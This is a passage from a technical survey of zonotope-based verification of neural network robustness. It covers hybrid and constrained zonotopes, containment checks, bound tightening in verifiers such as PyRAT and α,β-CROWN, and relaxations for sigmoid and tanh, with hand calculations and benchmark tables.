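With zBox on neuron a, the analysis treats a and b as independent and pairs the smallest a, 0, with the largest b, ε − 1, which gives a lower bound of 2.1 − ε on f. With zDiag, a is at least h − 1, so f is at least (h − 1) − h + 1.1 = 0.1. zSwitch therefore proves robustness up to ε = 2.1, fails from there to 3, and succeeds at every size above 3. The last two columns fall steadily, as they must for monotone analyses.

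The gap in DeepZ's proofs came from a slope that gradually passed through its ideal value. Here the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 3, and the bound jumps from almost −0.9 just below that point to 0.1 just above it. A bisection over [0, 5] first tests ε = 2.5, where the proof fails, and then converges to 2.1, although the verifier can prove robustness at ε = 5.

Using zDiag everywhere fails as soon as the first neuron becomes unstable, because it allows negative values of h and so makes b unstable too. DeepZ has the same problem in a milder form, with a bound of about −1.08 at ε = 4. zSwitch does better than either at this ε because it uses zBox for h and zDiag for a.

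Splitting the input can change zSwitch's choice even in the first layer, because it moves the centre of the range. On [−2, 3], zSwitch uses zDiag, which gives y − x a lower bound of 0. On the part [−2, 0.5], it uses zBox, and the lower bound drops to −0.5. CROWN's lower line jumps at the same threshold.

### The box error vector

All four transformers add a noise symbol for each unstable neuron. A zonotope for an MNIST image starts with 784 symbols, one per pixel. If half the neurons in a network with nine layers of 200 are unstable, the zonotope ends with 1,684 symbols, and every neuron in the last layer needs a coefficient for each symbol.

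The hybrid versions of DiffAI's transformers avoid this growth. They store the new errors in a box error vector, a list with one non-negative number per neuron, beside the shared noise symbols. The set then consists of all points

a + Ae + diag(b)η,

where a is the centre, A holds the coefficients of the shared symbols e, and b is the box error vector. Each ηᵢ ranges over [−1, 1] and affects only neuron i. A hybrid ReLU step scales row i of A by the slope and puts the approximation error into bᵢ, so A never gains a column. Mirman and colleagues call this shape a hybrid zonotope. If A is zero, it is an ordinary box, and if b is zero, it is an ordinary zonotope.

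An affine layer with weights W maps A to WA, as before, and b to |W|b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is exact for any single output, since Σ wᵢbᵢηᵢ ranges from −Σ |wᵢ|bᵢ to Σ |wᵢ|bᵢ, but it loses the dependence between outputs that share an error bᵢηᵢ. If one neuron's error reaches two neurons in the next layer, each receives an independent copy, and the copies don't cancel when a later layer subtracts one neuron from the other.

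The small network above shows what this can cost. After the first ReLU, h has only a box error. The next layer passes that error to the inputs of a and b as two unrelated errors, so the cancellation of h that made zSwitch succeed disappears. At ε = 4, the hybrid version of zSwitch, called hSwitch, pairs a = −1 with b = 3 and gets

−1 − 3 + 1.1 = −2.9,

compared with 0.1 for zSwitch and −1.9 for zBox. So hSwitch can be less precise than a plain box. It allows a to be negative, like a diagonal band, but it has lost the correlation that would have made the band worthwhile.

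hSwitch still keeps every correlation that runs through the input's own noise symbols, so it needs more computation and memory than a box. To pass through an affine layer, a box multiplies two vectors by a matrix, one of centres and one of half-widths. A hybrid zonotope for an MNIST image multiplies 786 vectors: the centre, the box error vector and the 784 columns of A. Graphics processors do many of these multiplications in parallel, so the running time may grow by less than the full factor of 393, but memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of vectors.

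This matters more for training than for verification, because a verifier analyses each image once, whereas DiffAI analyses it in every pass over the training data. The bound DiffAI computes consists of sums, products, absolute values and case distinctions, so gradient descent can optimise it directly, except where zSwitch jumps. Mirman and colleagues present their transformers as different trade-offs between efficiency and precision, and report that training with them produced large networks with certifiable robustness. The final proof can use a different transformer from the one used in training. Singh and colleagues, for example, verified DiffAI-trained networks with DeepZ.

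*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended DiffAI to much deeper architectures, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. It added "abstract layers", which let the designer balance precision against scalability, and a small language for training objectives that combine the usual loss with one computed from the abstract shape.

### Why containment between zonotopes is hard to decide

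To test an analysis for monotonicity on two nested cubes, a program has to check whether one output set contains the other. It can do this for boxes by comparing the ends of each interval, but zonotopes have no comparably simple test.

Checking one point is easy. A point lies in the zonotope with centre d and matrix H if some choice of noise values in [−1, 1] produces it, and a linear program can find out. To check a whole zonotope with centre c and matrix G, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, use the quantity

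r = max over α of min over β of ‖β‖∞, subject to Hβ = Gα + c − d,

where every entry of α lies in [−1, 1] and ‖β‖∞ is the largest absolute value in β. The inner minimum measures how far the outer zonotope must stretch about its centre to reach the point given by α. Containment holds exactly when r is at most 1. The inner minimum is a convex function of α, so its maximum lies at a corner of the cube of noise values. A zonotope with 30 noise symbols has a cube with more than a billion corners.

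Probably no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, because Kulmburg and Althoff proved in 2021 that the containment problem is co-NP-complete. A single corner of the inner shape that lies outside the outer one proves that containment fails, but no short proof that containment holds is known.

There is also a direct connection to neural networks, which Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, work out. They write a zonotope as a sum of line segments from the origin to vectors wᵢ. The furthest it extends in a direction x is then Σ max(0, wᵢ·x), which is a sum of ReLUs. One convex shape lies inside another if and only if it extends no further in any direction. Let Z⁺ be the inner zonotope and Z⁻ the outer one. Then Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻ exactly when the network

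f(x) = Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) over Z⁺ − Σ max(0, wⱼ·x) over Z⁻

is never positive.

For example, let Z⁻ be the unit square, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Z⁺ be the segment from the origin to (1, 1). The network is max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which is never positive, and the segment lies in the square. If the segment ends at (1, −1) instead, the first term becomes max(0, x₁ − x₂). At x = (1, −1) the network then outputs 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which is positive, so the square does not contain the segment. Checking whether one zonotope contains another is therefore a verification problem for a network with one hidden layer.

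In the plane, a zonotope with n noise symbols has at most 2n corners, so a program can check them all. In d dimensions, listing the corners takes time that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to d, and a hidden layer has as many dimensions as neurons, often hundreds. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that this growth rate is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic puzzles need exponential time.

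A faster test by Sadraddini and Tedrake solves one linear program. It can prove containment but sometimes fails to do so even when containment holds. Kulmburg and colleagues describe it as surprisingly accurate in practice and prove guarantees for its accuracy. It is still too slow for large layers because its running time grows with about the sixth power of the dimension.

### CH-Zonotope: a box error vector for cheap containment checks

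Robustness proofs don't need containment checks for ordinary feed-forward networks, but they do for networks that repeat one layer until its output stops changing. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, verify such networks, called monDEQs (monotone operator deep equilibrium models). Here "monotone" refers to a condition on the layer's weights that guarantees a unique final state for each input, and is unrelated to monotone analysis.

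Craft, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, applies an abstract transformer repeatedly until the new shape T lies inside the previous shape S. At that point T contains the final states for all inputs considered. The proof does not assume that the transformer is monotone. Because the transformer is sound, the real iteration maps every point of S into T. Since T lies inside S, the real iteration also maps every point of T into T and never leaves it. Müller and colleagues point out that the abstract iteration may leave T, because an abstract transformer need not be monotone. Further abstract steps are still sound, and Craft uses them to tighten the result.

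The containment check has to be fast, so Müller and colleagues introduce the CH-Zonotope (containing-hybrid zonotope). Like DiffAI's shape, it has a centre, shared noise symbols and a box error vector. In addition, the outer shape in the check must have exactly as many shared symbols as neurons, and its matrix A must be invertible.

With an invertible A, each column of the inner shape's matrix A′ has only one representation in terms of the outer shape's columns, and multiplying by A⁻¹ finds it. The search over β disappears. Write 1 for the vector of ones, a and a′ for the two centres, and b and b′ for the two box error vectors. The inner shape lies inside the outer one if every entry of

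|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹diag(m)|1, with m = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b),

is at most 1. The first term adds up how much of each outer column the inner columns use. The vector m collects whatever the outer box errors cannot absorb, including any distance between the centres, and the second term charges this to the outer columns too. The running time grows with the third power of the number of neurons, instead of about the sixth.

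The test is sound but can reject a valid containment. Suppose the outer shape has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which form a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), plus box errors of 0.5 in each coordinate. The inner shape is a square with half-width 1.2 and the same centre. It fits inside, since x₁ + x₂ reaches 2.4 on the square and 3 on the outer shape. If the square is a box error vector, m is 0.7 in each coordinate, both entries of the test equal 0.7, and the check succeeds. If two shared noise symbols generate the same square, both entries equal 1.2 and the check fails, because the outer box errors can only offset inner box errors and a shift of the centre.

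Craft's ReLU step generalises those of DiffAI and DeepZ. For an unstable neuron with slope λ, it multiplies the row of A by λ, changes the box error from b to λb + μ and the centre from a to λa + μ, where μ is half the height of the parallelogram with that slope. Setting λ = 0 gives zBox, λ = 1 gives zDiag, and the default is DeepZ's slope. (The published formula has the centre as a + μ. With zBox on [−1, 3] this would give the output range [1, 4], which leaves out 0, so the λ must be a missing factor.)

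Craft handles affine layers differently from DiffAI. Before each one, it turns the box errors into ordinary noise symbols, so neurons in the next layer share them correctly. On the small network above, with zSwitch's slopes, this restores the bound of 0.1 at ε = 4 that hSwitch lost. However, it adds one column per neuron at every affine layer. To stop the matrix from growing, Craft regularly replaces all the columns with a new set containing as many columns as there are neurons. It chooses the new directions by principal component analysis, writes each old column in terms of them, and makes each new column long enough to cover the sum of the old columns' absolute contributions in its direction. This enlarges the shape but keeps A invertible.

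Müller and colleagues measured what each part contributes on a monDEQ with 87 neurons, using 100 MNIST images and ε = 0.05. An attack failed on 75 of the images, so at most 75 could be certified.

| Version of Craft | Containment found | Images certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 30 | 17.5 s |
| Box errors only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Shared noise symbols only | 100 | 30 | 23.2 s |
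| Slopes not optimised | 100 | 24 | 7.8 s |
| No deliberate enlargement | 50 | 9 | 18.9 s |

The shared symbols provide all the precision in this test. Leaving out the box error vector loses no certificates, but it makes the method slower and so much more sensitive to the iteration's step size that no workable one was found for some combinations of network and solver. Craft normally makes the shape larger than necessary before applying the transformer, because a larger shape is easier to shrink. Without this step (last row), the verifier found containment for only half of the images.

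On a 40-neuron network at ε = 0.05, Craft certified 36 images and took 17 seconds per image, while an earlier method based on semidefinite programming certified 18 and took 196 seconds per image. Craft also handled networks with up to 800 neurons, compared with 87 for the earlier method.

### Another shape called a hybrid zonotope

In control theory, "hybrid zonotope" usually means something else. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses the name for a zonotope with two kinds of noise symbols, some that range over [−1, 1] and others that can only be −1 or 1. The symbols must also satisfy a set of linear equations. Each setting of the binary symbols selects one convex piece, so the shape can be a union of many pieces and need not be convex.

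A shape with binary symbols can represent the graph of an unstable ReLU exactly, with the flat part and the rising part as separate pieces. It loses no precision at a ReLU, but 20 binary symbols allow about a million combinations. Zhang and Xu limit the number of binary symbols, rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangle relaxations, and use convex relaxations for those they can't treat exactly within the limit. DiffAI's hybrid zonotope is the sum of a zonotope and a box. It is always convex, has no binary symbols, and approximates every unstable ReLU.

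## Adding box bounds to a zonotope: PyRAT and constrained zonotopes

Boxes and zonotopes lose precision in different places, so a verifier can run both on the same network and combine the results. The box and the zonotope each contain every possible output on their own, so their intersection does too. This differs from DiffAI, where the box error vector is one part of a single shape. The gain in precision depends on how early the two analyses share information.

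### Three ways to combine the shapes

The simplest method runs both analyses to the end and keeps the better final bound. On the small two-input network at ε = 0.3, DeepZ gives a lower bound of 0.117 on o₀ − o₁, and the box, with the subtraction folded into the last layer, gives 0.2, so the verifier reports 0.2. This method always matches the better analysis but cannot improve on it.

A verifier can instead intersect the box's interval with the range of the affine form for each neuron at every layer. It uses this intersection to decide whether the ReLU is stable and, if not, to compute the slope.

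Two successive ReLUs show the difference. Let x range over [−1, 1], y = ReLU(x) and z = ReLU(y). DeepZ's form for y is 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4, which spans [−1/2, 1], so DeepZ by itself treats the second ReLU as unstable. The box gives y the range [0, 1]. If the zonotope uses that range, the second ReLU is stable and z gets the same affine form as y. If a skip connection then computes z − y, the result is exactly 0. Without the exchange, the zonotope gives z − y the range [−1/3, 1/2] and the box gives [−1, 1], so intersecting the final ranges leaves [−1/3, 1/2].

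The most precise method adds linear inequalities to the zonotope, which makes it a constrained zonotope. The affine forms stay the same, but the noise values must satisfy every inequality. The inequality y ≥ 0 therefore restricts the noise symbols in y and, through them, every other neuron that contains those symbols, whereas an interval for y restricts only y.

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool), a verifier that the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, supports both the exchange and the inequalities. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that the tool runs a box by default because the box takes little time and its ReLU step is exact for each neuron. PyRAT intersects the box with the other shapes to tighten their results. In its constrained zonotopes, each unstable ReLU keeps DeepZ's parallelogram and adds two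 inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

### Which inequality repairs which proof

The network on which DeepZ succeeds at ε = 2 and fails at ε = 1.5 shows what the inequalities add. Its margin is f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.75x + 0.02, and at ε = 1.5 the input is x = 1 + 1.5e₁, with range [−0.5, 2.5]. DeepZ's form for y = ReLU(x) is

y = (25 + 30e₁ + 5e₂)/24.

The lower bound on f is −0.022 with DeepZ and −1.855 with the box, so keeping the better final bound still fails. Exchanging ranges between the two analyses also fails, because both give x the same range and the slope doesn't change. The box raises the lower end of y from −0.417 to 0, but there is no later ReLU where the new range could help.

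DeepZ's bound of −0.022 comes from e₁ = e₂ = −1, where x = −0.5 and y = −0.417. The inequality y ≥ 0 becomes 25 + 30e₁ + 5e₂ ≥ 0, which excludes this combination. The lowest remaining value of f is 0.02, which is the true minimum, so the proof succeeds.

The mirror case is f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.25x + 0.02 around x = −1, again at ε = 1.5. The input ranges over [−2.5, 0.5] and DeepZ's slope is 1/6. The bound is again −0.022, but it comes from the point x = 0.5, y = 0.083. The constraint y ≥ 0 does not exclude this point because y is positive, but y ≥ x does because it requires y to be at least 0.5 there.

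| Analysis (hand calculation) | Lower bound, −0.75x around 1 | Lower bound, −0.25x around −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −1.855 | −0.105 |
| DeepZ | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| Better of the two final bounds | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| Ranges exchanged at every layer | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| DeepZ with y ≥ 0 | 0.020 | −0.022 |
| DeepZ with y ≥ x | −0.022 | 0.020 |
| DeepZ with both | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The pattern follows from the slopes. Averaging y ≥ λx and y ≥ 0 with different weights gives a valid inequality y ≥ λ′x for any λ′ between 0 and λ. Averaging y ≥ λx with y ≥ x instead gives any slope between λ and 1. The original network needs a slope of 0.75 and DeepZ's is 0.833, so adding y ≥ 0 makes the needed slope available. The mirror case needs 0.25 and DeepZ's slope is 0.167, so only y ≥ x can help. With both inequalities, the verifier in effect chooses the slope of the lower line based on the weights of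 later layers.

Together, the two inequalities cut the parallelogram down to the triangle relaxation. This closes the gap in DeepZ's proofs on the original network. As with the triangle, the analysis of a deeper network is monotone if the verifier also uses the inequalities to compute the ranges of hidden neurons, and computes those ranges exactly. The limit on single-neuron relaxations applies here too.

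Inequalities also solve AI2's problem with cutting a zonotope at zero. In AI2's example, the part of the hexagon with v₁ ≥ 0 is a pentagon, which is not a zonotope. A constrained zonotope represents it exactly by keeping the same affine forms and adding the inequality 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃ ≥ 0. PyRAT adds such an inequality to each case when it splits an unstable ReLU in branch and bound.

### Computing a bound under inequalities

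With the inequalities, computing each neuron's range becomes a linear program. Lemesle and colleagues decided against a standard solver because solvers slow down as constraints accumulate and rounding errors can make their results unsound.

PyRAT instead uses Lagrange multipliers. To bound f under the constraint y ≥ 0, choose any number κ ≥ 0 and compute the ordinary zonotope bound of f − κy. Wherever y is non-negative, f is at least f − κy, so the result is a valid lower bound on f. For the original network at ε = 1.5, the bound is

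0.312 − 1.042κ − |0.125 − 1.25κ| − 0.208·|1 − κ|.

At κ = 0 the bound is −0.022, the same as DeepZ's. It rises to −0.001 at κ = 0.05 and 0.020 at κ = 0.1, then falls to −0.188 at κ = 0.2. The best multiplier gives the same answer as the linear program, while a poor one gives a bound that is weak but still sound.

With many constraints, PyRAT uses one multiplier per constraint and improves them all by gradient ascent. The bound is sound whenever the ascent stops, but stopping early can break monotonicity, as in α-CROWN's search for slopes.

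### What the inequalities gain and cost

Lemesle and colleagues compared plain and constrained zonotopes on three benchmarks. ACAS Xu is a set of small five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance, LinearizeNN has four inputs, and CIFAR-100 consists of colour photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the number of properties that a single analysis proved without splitting, and the total time for the benchmark.

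| Benchmark | Properties | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 3 (12 s) | 10 (52 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 4 (27 s) | 42 (137 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 (100 s) | 8 (262 s) |

On ACAS Xu, the inequalities increased the number of proofs tenfold and the running time fivefold. Splitting the input narrows the difference. With splitting, plain zonotopes proved 133 of the ACAS Xu properties in 3,377 seconds, and constrained zonotopes proved 138 in 2,921 seconds. On LinearizeNN, both proved 58 properties and found counterexamples to the other two, but plain zonotopes took 123 seconds and constrained zonotopes took 192.

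The trade-off is clearest for a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. PyRAT proved the network's four properties by splitting the input, which needed 14,124 analyses with plain zonotopes and 4,576 with constrained ones. Each constrained analysis took about five times as long, so the whole proof took 140 seconds with constrained zonotopes and 95 with plain ones.

Splitting the input helps little for images, because there are thousands of pixels to split. On CIFAR-100, it left the number of proofs at eight, whereas splitting on ReLUs raised it to 32. PyRAT used its box in all of these experiments, so they measure the value of the inequalities but not of the exchange.

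*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses constrained zonotopes to bound the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantised version over a cube of inputs. Quantisation stores the network's weights and activations as integers of a few bits, which saves memory and time but changes the outputs. The method propagates one zonotope through each network and subtracts the results.

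For unstable ReLUs in the original network, Debbas and colleagues add the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, as PyRAT does. The quantised network rounds each activation to an integer and then limits it to the range from 0 to a maximum C. They enclose both steps in one parallelogram with one new noise symbol, and add a lower and an upper bound on the output as inequalities. They solve linear programs only for the final outputs, with a limit of two seconds each. If a program doesn't finish in time, they use the plain zonotope's bound.

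The table shows the average width of the error bounds and the running time for ten ACAS Xu networks at three bit-widths. It includes a symbolic method, DRA-Sym, for comparison.

| ε | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | DRA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6/256 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13/256 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
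| 26/256 | 1,108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

The inequalities narrow the bounds by 36% to 39% at every perturbation size, but they multiply the running time by roughly 100 or more. At larger perturbations, most of the remaining width is probably imprecision in the analysis, since coarser rounding should cause larger errors, but both zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits at ε = 19/256.

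Debbas and colleagues also tried a fuller set of up to four inequalities per rounded neuron, which describes the convex hull exactly. This tighter enclosure of each neuron made almost no difference to precision, changing the average widths by at most 0.011, and the simpler version ran 35% to 46% faster.

Their design does not guarantee monotone results, because it computes the ranges of hidden neurons from the plain affine forms and uses the inequalities only at the end.

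### When a tighter range loosens the result

Jordan and colleagues use the exchange of ranges to improve DeepZ's ReLU step. If a box gives a neuron a tighter range than its affine form does, they compute the slope and the error from the overlap of the two ranges. They state that the resulting zonotope lies strictly inside DeepZ's whenever the box excludes part of the original zonotope.

A hand calculation shows that this is not true in general. Suppose a hidden neuron's affine form spans [−1, 3], and a box proves that x ≤ 1. With the original range, DeepZ's slope is 3/4. The lower line is then y ≥ 0.75x, so y − 0.75x has a lower bound of 0, which is exact. With the range [−1, 1] the slope becomes 1/2, and the verifier knows only that

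y − 0.75x ≥ −0.25x.

At x = 1 the right-hand side is −0.25. If the verifier uses the box only to compute the slope and then goes back to the affine form of x, which still reaches 3, the bound falls to −0.75.

Even the range of a single output can grow. If the affine form spans [−3, 1] and the box bound gives x ≥ −1, the slope rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and DeepZ's output range grows from [−0.75, 1] to [−1.5, 1]. Raising the lower end reduces the error but increases the slope u/(u − l), whereas the proof by Jordan and colleagues assumes that a tighter range reduces both.

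Making a neuron stable can also loosen a bound. In the example of two successive ReLUs, the exchange gave the exact value of z − y, but it lowers the zonotope's bound on z − x/4 from −1/12 to −1/4. This is because the affine form copied from y reaches further below zero than the one DeepZ would have computed for z.

Both the old and new results are sound in all these cases, so the verifier can compute both and keep the better bound, which restores the 0 in the first example. It can also keep the old slope and use the tighter range only to recompute the error.

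Adding both inequalities removes the cause of the problem. On the range [−1, 1], DeepZ's upper line is y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. Together with y ≥ x, it implies x ≤ 1, so the inequalities apply the box's bound to the noise symbols in x. The bound on y − 0.75x is then 0 again, because a tighter range always gives a smaller triangle.

Jordan and colleagues found that boxes from interval bound propagation barely improved DeepZ. A plain box is rarely tighter than a zonotope after several affine layers. Boxes from BDD+, a slower method that optimises its bounds, helped more. On a fully connected MNIST network with 960 neurons, they raised ZonoDual's lower bound after the first stage of optimisation from −16.52 to −13.02, while the running time grew from 6.0 to 11.3 seconds. By the last stage, the bound was −4.47 after 107 seconds with these boxes and −5.63 after 169 seconds without them.

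Jordan and colleagues also use the boxes in a second way, which avoids the risk from changing slopes. ZonoDual minimises a function over the polygon formed by two neurons, and when a box is available, it can minimise over only the part of the polygon inside the box. For m noise symbols there are at most 2m + 9 points to check, so the restriction adds little to the running time.

### Bound tightening in current verifiers

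Analyses that use neither boxes nor zonotopes can also exchange ranges. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) runs two versions of CROWN side by side. Both use the top edge of the triangle, but the lower line has slope 0 in one and slope 1 in the other. At every layer, both versions continue with the same range for each neuron, formed from the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds.

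DROWN takes about twice as long as a single run. Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 4.68 times larger on Transformers. On the worked network at ε = 1.5, the two lower lines give −1.855 and −0.105, so DROWN fails there, as the exchange between a box and DeepZ did.

The strongest verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares them on shared benchmarks. According to Lemesle and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024, and PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024. α,β-CROWN won again in 2025 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). It builds on CROWN and does not use zonotopes.

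Clip-and-Verify is part of α,β-CROWN and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons during branch and bound. When the verifier splits a ReLU, the new case also restricts the possible inputs, which could tighten ranges throughout the network. Earlier versions mostly kept the initial ranges to save time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case and their method takes 0.3 seconds.

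Relaxed clipping and complete clipping both turn each split into a linear inequality on the inputs. Relaxed clipping then shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying the inequality. Complete clipping keeps the inequality as a constraint when bounding each selected neuron.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and suppose a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Relaxed clipping reduces both ranges to [−1, 0], which raises the lower bound on −x₁ − x₂ from −2 to 0. Complete clipping gives the exact lower bound, 1.

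Complete clipping uses the same multipliers as PyRAT, but with network inputs in place of noise symbols. For a single inequality, Zhou and colleagues find the best multiplier exactly, without gradient ascent. The bound is piecewise linear in the multiplier and changes slope only where a coefficient becomes zero, so its maximum is at one of these points or where the multiplier is zero. In the calculation for y ≥ 0 above, the slope changes at κ = 0.1 and κ = 1, and the maximum is at κ = 0.1. For several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

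Relaxed clipping also avoids the loosening in Jordan and colleagues' ReLU step. It evaluates stored linear bounds on the smaller input box without changing their slopes, so the ranges it computes for hidden neurons cannot get wider.

The effect on running time varied. On ACAS Xu, relaxed clipping reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 3.1 million and the time from 281 to 151 seconds. Complete clipping needed only 1.5 million cases but took longer than relaxed clipping, at 169 seconds. On the benchmark nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The largest reduction, 96%, came on lsnc, a set of control problems.

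The table shows how many properties each verifier proved on five competition benchmarks. The baseline is α,β-CROWN without clipping. The last column shows results with complete clipping, and the PyRAT figures come from the 2024 competition.

| Benchmark | PyRAT | Baseline | With Clip-and-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 137 | 138 | 139 |
| lsnc | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| nn4sys | 53 | 194 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68 | 119 | 126 |
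| TinyImageNet | 49 | 135 | 140 |

PyRAT nearly matches the others on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs to split, but takes 1,484 seconds. It falls far behind on the two image benchmarks. Lemesle and colleagues attribute this mainly to weaknesses in how PyRAT chooses which ReLUs to split.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Fit-LRP*, take a different approach for control systems, where the set of inputs is often not a box. They apply the exact shape of the input set only to the final linear bound and leave the hidden neurons' ranges unchanged. This requires one small linear program for each convex piece of the set. On the hardest region they tested, the method reduced the number of cases by a factor of 47. It would gain nothing for robustness on a cube, because a verifier already computes the exact minimum of a linear function over a box.

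## Sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers: from DeepZ to DeepT

A ReLU is straight on each side of zero, so a zonotope loses no precision at a stable neuron. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are curved, so a zonotope loses precision at every neuron that uses them, however small the perturbation. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, add two more non-linear operations. They multiply uncertain quantities by each other, and they apply softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

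### DeepZ's rule for S-shaped functions

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions: they never decrease, and their slope rises up to some point and then falls. Singh and colleagues enclose such a function f over [l, u] between two parallel lines of slope λ, as they do for a ReLU. Here they also require the output range to be exactly [f(l), f(u)], so the lower line must pass through (l, f(l)) and the upper line through (u, f(u)).

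These lines enclose the graph if f(x) − λx never decreases on the range, because its values then lie between those at l and u. This holds when λ is no larger than the derivative f′(x) anywhere on the range. Since f′ rises and then falls, its smallest value lies at one of the two ends, and DeepZ uses

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

A steeper slope would be unsound. If f′(u) is the smaller derivative, for instance, a steeper line through (u, f(u)) passes below the graph just to the left of u. A shallower slope is sound but makes the parallelogram taller. DeepZ's choice therefore has the smallest area among the parallelograms with the exact output range. The new affine form is

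y = λx + ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) + ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))·e,

where e is a new noise symbol. For tanh on [−1, 1] this gives y = 0.420x + 0.342e, with the range [−0.762, 0.762].

(The published definition of "S-shaped" has the sign of the second derivative reversed. Taken literally, it includes x³, for which the rule is unsound. On [−1, 2] the rule would return the line y = 3x + 2 without any error term, which gives 5 at x = 1 instead of 1.)

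Unlike DeepZ's ReLU rule, this rule is monotone. Take a smaller range [p, q] inside [l, u] and call its slope ν. Since λ is the smallest derivative on the larger range, ν is at least λ. For every x in [p, q], the lower lines then satisfy

f(p) + ν(x − p) ≥ f(p) + λ(x − p) ≥ f(l) + λ(x − l).

The first step holds because x ≥ p. The second holds because the point (p, f(p)) lies on the graph, so it is on or above the lower line for the larger range. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the smaller range's upper line is never above the larger one's. The smaller parallelogram therefore lies inside the larger one, as the general argument for monotone relaxations requires. So, apart from rounding effects, DeepZ is monotone on any network whose only non-linear layers are sigmoid or tanh.

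The proof uses only that λ is the smallest derivative on the range, so the same construction works for other functions. For an unstable ReLU, the derivative is 0 at l and 1 at u, so the construction gives slope 0 and the lines y = 0 and y = u, which is the box (DiffAI's zBox). For ReLUs, DeepZ instead gives up the exact output range to get a smaller area, and loses monotonicity as a result.

The rule for S-shaped functions keeps little of the correlation between input and output once either end of the input range reaches the flat part of the curve. For tanh on [−1, 3], the rule uses a slope of 0.0099, although tanh has slope 1 at zero. The output is then almost an independent interval, as in a box analysis.

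### The chord slope

A designer can instead take the slope of the chord between the two ends of the graph,

m = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l),

and find the smallest and largest values of f(x) − mx on the range to place the two lines. For tanh on [−1, 1], m is 0.762 and the error is ±0.082, so the parallelogram is about a quarter as tall as DeepZ's. Its output range of ±0.843 is wider, however, and includes impossible values. For an unstable ReLU the chord runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l), which is DeepZ's slope. DeepZ therefore uses the chord slope for ReLUs and the smallest derivative for S-shaped functions.

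The chord rule has the same weakness for tanh as for ReLU. The table shows hand-calculated lower bounds on tanh(x) − 0.482x for x in [−ε, ε].

| ε | True minimum | Chord slope | DeepZ's rule | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.221 | −0.235 | −0.221 | −0.703 |
| 1 | −0.283 | −0.361 | −0.404 | −1.244 |
| 1.5 | −0.283 | −0.365 | −1.086 | −1.628 |
| 2 | −0.283 | −0.283 | −1.645 | −1.928 |
| 2.5 | −0.283 | −0.586 | −2.059 | −2.192 |

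When ε increases from 1.5 to 2, the chord rule's bound improves from −0.365 to −0.283, because the chord's slope falls from 0.603 to 0.482, which almost cancels the linear term. At x = −1.5, the lower line is at −1.088 for the smaller range and −1.006 for the larger, so the smaller parallelogram extends below the larger one there.

Adding 0.3 to the function gives a margin that is always positive. The chord rule proves that the margin is positive up to about ε = 0.69, and again between about 1.92 and 2.03. DeepZ's rule proves it up to about 0.92 and fails at every larger ε. DeepZ's rule is exact while its slope stays above 0.482, up to ε = 0.907, and then becomes much looser than the chord rule. Neither rule is better at every ε, even for this function.

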